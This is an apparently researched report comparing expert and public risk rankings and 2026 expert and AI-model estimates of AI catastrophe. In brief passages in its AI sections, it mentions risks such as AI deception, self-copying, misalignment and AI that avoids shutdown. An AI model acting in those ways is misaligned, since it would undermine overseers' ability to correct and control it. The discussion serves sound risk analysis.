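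The staff had deliberately ignored whether risks were voluntary, familiar or fairly shared. Hazardous waste shows how much this omission can matter. It put few people in danger, so the total national risk was small, but some of them faced a serious risk they had not chosen. Poll respondents knew the problem was local. In Roper's data, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. They may have wanted to protect the few people who lived near a site, or they may have seen a lot of news about such sites.

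Lack of knowledge better explains why the public ranked global warming last. Allen expected people to rank it much higher once they had heard more about it, and he thought concern was already rising. Specialists identified this serious problem before the public did.

The two groups also differed in preparation, which may explain part of the gap. The staff had spent months studying the evidence and arguing with colleagues, while Roper's respondents answered an interviewer's questions without preparation.

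### The Carnegie Mellon ranking method

A team at Carnegie Mellon University tried to remove that imbalance. It included Granger Morgan, the engineer who advises against pooling experts' estimates. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that most earlier exercises had described risks inconsistently and that nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible. Their method has five steps:

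1. Specialists define the risks and sort them into categories. Splitting "infectious disease" into five smaller risks would push each of them down the list, so the team advises using categories that match how the responsible organisation divides its work.
2. The specialists choose the attributes that will describe every risk. These include expected deaths and illnesses, but also how well scientists understand the risk and how far people can control their exposure.
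3. They write a summary sheet of about four pages for each risk. The first page has the same table of attributes for all of them, with ranges for uncertain figures.
4. Participants study the sheets and privately rank the risks as wholes, which the team calls a holistic ranking. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers calculate the ranking that those weights imply.
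5. Participants discuss the risks in a small group and agree on a group ranking, then privately rank them again. The organisers report the results along with the reasons for any disagreement.

The team's National Science Foundation (1995) grant called for both kinds of ranking, to reduce the influence of any one procedure or framing. An invented example shows how one can check the other. Suppose a participant ranks three risks to schoolchildren with a chemical leak first, bus accidents second and infectious disease third. The same participant gives deaths 50% of the weight, illness and injury 30%, and lack of control 20%. Each risk has a score from 0 to 100 on each attribute:

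| Risk | Deaths | Illness and injury | Lack of control | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 60 | 100 | 40 | 68 |
| Bus accidents | 80 | 30 | 60 | 61 |
| Chemical leak | 20 | 20 | 100 | 36 |

The weights give the opposite order. For the leak to come first, lack of control would need slightly more than half of the total weight, if the other two attributes kept their 5 to 3 ratio. The participant may accept that weight, decide the leak is less important than it first seemed, or point to a concern the table leaves out. The check shows the participant what each ranking implies, but not which one is right.

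### Tests on school risks

The team tested the method on the health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. Because the school was invented, the researchers could control all the information and no participant had a child there. After trials with lay groups, the team ran a larger study with 218 risk managers, many of them attending a short course at Harvard.

The managers' holistic rankings were reasonably consistent with the rankings calculated from their weights, both for individuals and for groups. Most participants were satisfied with their group's decision process and ranking. Different groups produced similar rankings, even though they did not always agree on which attributes mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of risks, so good results on one list may not carry over to another.

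This is better evidence of stability than the six American nanotechnology panels provided, because the groups had to rank specific risks and could not just call for regulation in general. But they all worked from the same sheets. Other specialists might have chosen different attributes or reported different death rates, and the test could not show how much that would change the result. The team's tests also mainly measured agreement among lay people and among managers, so they provide less evidence about whether lay people and managers would agree with each other.

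Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue in *2000 Progress Report* that decision makers need both the final ranking and a "thick description" of where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. A ranking alone can hide disagreement, just as an average of experts' probabilities can.

### Homeland security

Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis later used the method with members of the American public. They chose ten hazards: earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes, pandemic influenza, a terrorist nuclear detonation, bombings, anthrax attacks, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, toxic industrial chemicals and oil spills.

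The sheets described these hazards with 17 attributes, drawing on more than 400 reports and publications. For deaths and economic damage, they gave both the yearly average and the worst single event. The average alone would have hidden most of what makes a nuclear detonation frightening, and the worst case alone would have made it look like the obvious top priority. The sheets also covered psychological harm, disruption of government services and the quality of the science.

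Participants were generally more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism, even though terrorists intend to cause dread and the sheets described the worst cases. With good information and time to think, lay people did not simply rank the most frightening event first. But there was no expert group to compare them with, and the researchers did not claim that the participants represented the country. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), which compares the method with a national survey, notes that earlier studies had assessed it only in absolute terms.

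According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, officials at the US Department of Homeland Security used an adapted version of the method to agree on which cross-border threats stood out. The list included terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species.

### What a gap in rankings means

Cass Sunstein thinks much of the gap between experts and the public comes from mistakes the public makes. People judge risks by the examples that come to mind, ignore how unlikely an outcome is when it frightens them, and overlook the costs of regulation. He accepts that people may have good reasons to care about more than the number of deaths, but he wants officials to respond to values people still hold after looking at the facts, not to mistaken beliefs.

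Such errors are well documented. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how often students and members of the League of Women Voters thought 41 causes of death occurred. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed about as many as stroke, which actually killed 11 times as many. Their errors closely resembled the pattern of newspaper coverage, though the researchers could not tell whether newspapers had shaped people's views or reflected them.

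The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. One group estimated influenza's death rate directly, averaging 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Another group was told that 80 million people caught influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them died, which worked out at 6 per 100,000. Differences in people's values can't explain this gap, because both groups were estimating the same fact.

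But experts make similar mistakes when they lack data. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. Experienced car mechanics were almost as bad as lay people at noticing that major causes were missing from a diagram of why cars fail to start. Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest where experts have good statistics, as they do for stroke, and weaker for rare disasters, where experts, like lay people, rely on judgement.

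Slovic argues that choosing how to count deaths is also a choice of values. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer in deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous in deaths per worker. Both figures are correct, so a mining company could cite the first and a union the second. A National Academies guide to risk controversies likewise argues that lay people and experts often solve different problems.

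The 30-item study gives Slovic important support, because people who gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in a normal year still ranked it as the greatest risk. But the researchers had asked about the risk of dying, and some participants may have answered with their general feelings about the technology instead. The study also can't show that every quality that raises perceived risk deserves weight in policy. Giving extra weight to a risk because one group imposes it on another is easier to defend than doing so because the risk is unfamiliar.

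The legal scholar Dan Kahan gives a third explanation. He argues that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit their worldview, especially their attitudes to hierarchy versus equality and individual freedom versus collective responsibility. In an experiment with about 1,800 Americans, Kahan, Slovic and their colleagues gave some participants balanced information about nanotechnology. People with opposing worldviews had similar opinions without the information, but those who received it split along cultural lines. Better information increased the disagreement, which is awkward for Sunstein and for anyone who expects a balanced briefing to bring a citizens' panel closer to agreement.

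In a later study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan found that the people with the best science knowledge and number skills were the most divided by worldview over climate change.

Experts have loyalties and worldviews too, which can influence their judgments of risk. Slovic and his colleagues found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did, though this may reflect their employers more than their worldviews. Kahan's research suggests that training can limit the influence of worldviews. In one experiment, judges with opposing worldviews gave similar answers to legal questions, although they were as divided as the public over risks such as climate change. Their professional habits protected them only within their field. A biologist's politics may therefore have little effect on their view of how a pathogen spreads but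 still shape their view of how strictly the government should regulate laboratories.

The Carnegie Mellon results fit Sunstein's view better than Kahan's, since managers who disagreed about the importance of attributes still produced similar rankings from shared facts. But the risks were set in a fictitious school, so the managers had little to disagree about politically. A stronger test would give experts and lay people the same sheets on a controversial risk and measure their views before and after. If the gap between the groups closed, most of it was probably error. If it remained and matched the weights people gave to fairness or catastrophe, values would be the better explanation. If both groups split by worldview, Kahan's view would be the better explanation.

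## What experts estimate about AI catastrophe, and how reliable they are

Two large expert panels have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. In a Delphi study from June 2026, specialists gave some risks about a 20% chance of causing one. In a separate panel in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3%. The two panels defined catastrophe very differently, which probably explains most of the gap. The choice of experts, the question format and the method of combining answers may explain some of the rest.

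### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through their own database, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. Most lived in North America or Europe, and 68% were men.

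The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The list of 24 risks came from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 entries from 74 existing lists. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 rated AI's lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale described ten kinds of harm, including these three:

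| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
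| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The team originally set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. They raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. This change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

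| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use by people, so an AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both categories. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, which could cause either of the other two.

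Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

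The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 of a point separates first from fifth. Ranking risks by average level also differs from ranking them by expected harm, because it treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as no bigger than the step from 3 to 4, even though level 5 has no upper limit on deaths. Experts gave AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals or values, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. That is higher than their estimate for false information, but misalignment did not make the top five.

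Pragmatic mitigations also change how the risks rank. Competitive dynamics falls well below the other leading risks, while environmental harm ties with weapons and dangerous capabilities at 12%, followed by inequality and unemployment at 11%. Experts still give every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The study can't show whether the largest reductions came from confidence in the mitigations or from high initial estimates that had more room to fall.

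The team also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Even the leading concern got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had chosen at random.

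Some of these choices did not match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity. Everyone chose top concerns, but only people with relevant expertise rated severity. Experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or worrying about something the severity scale left out. The Carnegie Mellon method described earlier would have shown participants this mismatch and let them reconsider, but the Delphi study only reported it.

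### LEAP's much lower estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same people about AI. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

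Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall medians. The experts also gave estimates for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for rapid progress, where by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

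| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

### Why the two panels differ

LEAP's threshold for deaths is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is about 800 times the Delphi study's. An event that killed no one could also count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study if it caused $100 billion in losses or a global loss of privacy.

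Another question in the same LEAP survey shows how much the definition of catastrophe can matter. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, about 30 times their estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity. They also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, similar to many of the Delphi figures, though the comparison is imprecise because 50 deaths is far easier to reach than a million. Still, experts who give 0.3% on one definition can come close to the Delphi panel's estimates on another.

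The way each study combined its experts' estimates may also have widened the gap. Saeri and colleagues averaged the probabilities, while LEAP reports medians. In the earlier example of five experts, the median was 1% and the mean was 9.2%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the choice between mean and median could matter here too.

The two panels also recruited different people. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risks and rated the ones they knew best, whereas many of LEAP's experts do not work on AI risk. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Timing is less likely to explain the difference in estimates, because LEAP collected its lower estimates about six months later, after further rapid AI progress.

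The answer format may have raised the Delphi figures. An expert with no idea how severe a harm would be might divide the 100 points equally, which would give catastrophe 20%. That is close to the figures for the highest-rated risks, although nobody knows how many experts reasoned this way.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a 2022 public survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was about a million times lower among people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than among those who answered in percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* discusses this result. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but had no data to show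 by how much.

LEAP has had problems with wording too. In 2025, it asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. But someone sure that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

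### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put the same questions to 169 experts and superforecasters. They forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with many shorter-term events. Participants exchanged written arguments and could earn bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what others would say.

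The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while the AI experts put it at about 3%.

Few participants changed their minds. Some later complained that written comments were a poor way to discuss complex questions. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about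 AI risk is common.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people more time to talk in a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

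Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this change came from outside the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

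The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

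Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The two sides were much closer on a longer timescale. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Several sceptics also considered their own low estimates for this century far too high for comfort. One thought a 1% chance of a disaster killing most of humanity would justify the same policies as a 25% chance. That may be true of the decision whether to act at all, but the difference between 1% and 25% matters a lot when AI competes with other risks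 for the same budget.

### What the first 38 questions showed

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

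The typical participant still did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited both rules. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

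Both groups badly underestimated AI. They had given these probabilities to what happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

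The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast technological progress in general.

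Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the rest, so governments would not settle the dispute about catastrophe by giving them more weight, much as Cooke's model does using seed questions. With only 38 questions, the researchers could have missed a weak correlation. More results will be available in 2030.

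### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By late 2026, more forecasts could be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compares them with what happened. His own forecasts for two tests, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were higher than those of most experts, superforecasters and members of the public, but still much too low.

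| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
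| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues noted that most LEAP forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about superintelligence. The leaders' expectations about the speed of progress have so far been closer to what happened.

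Mathematics was the biggest surprise. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem of the kind found among the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move, though formal validation could take several years.

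LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about these problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. The experts' figure for 2040 was 60%.

These forecasts may have been better than they look, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030. LEAP could still record the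 wrong answer for 2030 if acceptance takes too long. However, a two-year delay does not explain the survey median of 2054.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The clearest errors concern AI's capabilities rather than the speed of its economic effects.

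The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" has since risen from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

### Does underestimating capabilities mean underestimating risk?

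Experts expect more capable AI to be more dangerous. LEAP's estimate for 2030 is about 12 times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, mainly because governments and society would have less time to adapt. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found a similar pattern among 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

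These conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much the risk estimates should rise. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. If rapid progress had a 20% chance, LEAP's figures would imply a risk of 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08%, or 0.26%, by 2030. Someone who had badly underestimated the pace of AI progress and raised that chance to 50% would roughly double their risk estimate, to 0.54%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 1%, still far below the concerned group's estimates in the follow-up study.

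Better capability forecasts probably would not settle the argument. In the follow-up study, progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux of the disagreement, which was mostly about AI's goals and society's response. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most, also gave a higher chance than the experts (70% versus 62%) of an event by 2050 that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage.

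Forecasters may also underestimate how quickly governments respond. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not meet the forecast's criteria, because the models were already public, but it showed that the US government was willing to intervene. If governments act sooner than experts expected, they could offset some of the added danger from faster AI progress. The errors in forecasting capabilities are a reason to raise the low estimates of risk somewhat, but they do not show that the highest estimates are right.

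### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that reports the median forecast of catastrophic risks from four OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard updates every week, whereas human panels take months to organise, which is one of their main weaknesses.

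The models' first estimates of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had estimated 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so choosing different models could change the result considerably. The models can also find LEAP's published forecasts online, so any agreement with the experts is not independent confirmation.

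AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, and its thresholds contain value judgments too. For example, it equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death, which is 22 times the figure the Delphi study's thresholds imply.

The best argument for trusting these models is their record on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. More importantly, the 2022 tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, so a good record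 on ordinary questions does not show that a model's catastrophe estimates are right.

Lorenz and Fritz tested AI models in a Delphi process in which five AI "experts" each played a different role, such as a malware analyst or an intelligence specialist. They first used questions with known answers. The panel saw how various AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity tests and estimated a score that the researchers had withheld. The two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for simply predicting the average score. The estimates became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, so the models were using real information about them.

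The researchers then used the models to repeat studies that human experts had already done. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on how much AI would help someone write malware, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The models did less well on long-range questions. Their estimate of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050, under strong warming, was about 65 millimetres, around half the human experts' median of 120.

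Agreement among AI panellists can be misleading. Discussion made each panel look more certain without bringing different models much closer together. The average difference between estimates from roles played by the same model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the average difference between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. The panellists' stated ranges also missed the true answer at least 20% of the time, and 61% of the time on one test.

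Comparing the models with human experts cannot show whether either group is right about catastrophe. As Lorenz and Fritz point out, many risk models depend on quantities that nobody can observe, such as how often an attacker with certain skills would succeed under certain conditions. AIRO's forecasts do have dates, but most are years away. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, scoring will barely separate the models' 0.47% from the LEAP experts' 0.3%, as in the earlier Brier score example.

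*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on specific estimates of extinction risk. A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. This is a strong objection to treating 0.3% or 20% as a measurement, but a less convincing reason to ignore the estimates altogether, because a government that spends nothing on a risk is also judging how likely it is.

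Forecasts of less extreme harms are easier to check. The Delphi panel's high estimates would look doubtful if none of the 24 risks caused a catastrophe by September 2030, although people could still argue about whether AI was responsible for a particular loss. LEAP's experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expected them to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow or $31 billion if it was rapid.

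## What lay people conclude about AI risk and other rare catastrophes

Members of a citizens' panel would have to treat a 1% chance differently from a 0.1% chance, and a million deaths differently from a thousand, to use experts' estimates of AI catastrophe. In experiments, people often do neither. Lay people did better than those experiments suggest when NASA asked them about asteroid impacts in 2014. Panels on AI have rarely been tested in a similar way, because their organisers usually asked about other topics.

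### Small chances, large numbers and vivid stories

Cass Sunstein uses the term **probability neglect** for reacting to how bad an outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20, or a possible electric shock that was painful but not dangerous. These were the median answers:

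| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. This may be partly because nobody faced a real shock and a shock is hard to price. Still, people who barely distinguish 1% from 99% could easily miss the difference between 0.3% and 1%, which reversed the ranking of fraud and the pandemic in the invented example.

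People can also be insensitive to the number of victims. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, although the grant was the same size. A panel on AI could make a similar mistake by dismissing a safeguard that would save 10,000 lives because the scenario under discussion involved millions of deaths.

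Vivid stories can raise probability estimates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Their average answer was 2.2%. Another group put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%. A California earthquake is only one possible cause, so a flood caused by one can't be more likely than a flood from any cause.

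Experts make this mistake too. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked similar questions of 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14% chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated a 0.47% chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. A detailed story about an AI model helping a cult to build a weapon could similarly mislead both a citizens' panel and the experts who brief it.

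People sometimes reason better about risks presented as counts of people instead of percentages. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 German doctors to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The doctors got 10% of the problems right with percentages and 46% with counts. But counts can also make a risk more frightening. Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When the file gave a 20% chance of violence, 21% refused. When it said that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused, perhaps because the count made them picture violent people. Counts are also awkward for an event that can happen only once, such as a global AI catastrophe, because there are no similar cases to count.

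Discussion reduces some errors. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin tested people for the error in the flood example, which is rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Of people working alone, 58% made the error, compared with 26% of groups of three. However, in a 1996 review, Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer found that groups are not consistently less biased than individuals, and can amplify a bias that most members share. Discussion is most likely to help when one member can prove the right answer to the others. A member can do this in the flood example, but not when the question is how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves.

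### NASA's asteroid forums

An asteroid impact is a rare catastrophe whose probability scientists can calculate from physics. In November 2014, NASA and ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers, held one-day asteroid forums in Phoenix and Boston. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015), in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, describe how they ran the forums.

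ECAST advertised through the press, social media and Craigslist, and 466 people applied. The organisers chose participants to match each state's population on characteristics such as age, education and ethnicity. They gave low priority to space professionals and enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew and who might have dominated the discussion. In the end 186 people took part, very few of whom had left school without a diploma. Because all the participants had answered an advertisement, they were probably more interested in the subject than most Americans.

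Participants received written background a few days before the forum. On the day, they watched a 40-minute planetarium show, and a short video before each of four sessions. They talked at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator and sent questions to NASA experts, whose answers appeared on a screen for everyone. NASA staff helped choose the questions and reviewed the briefing material. The organisers also ran an online version into early 2015, but too few people joined for them to analyse the results.

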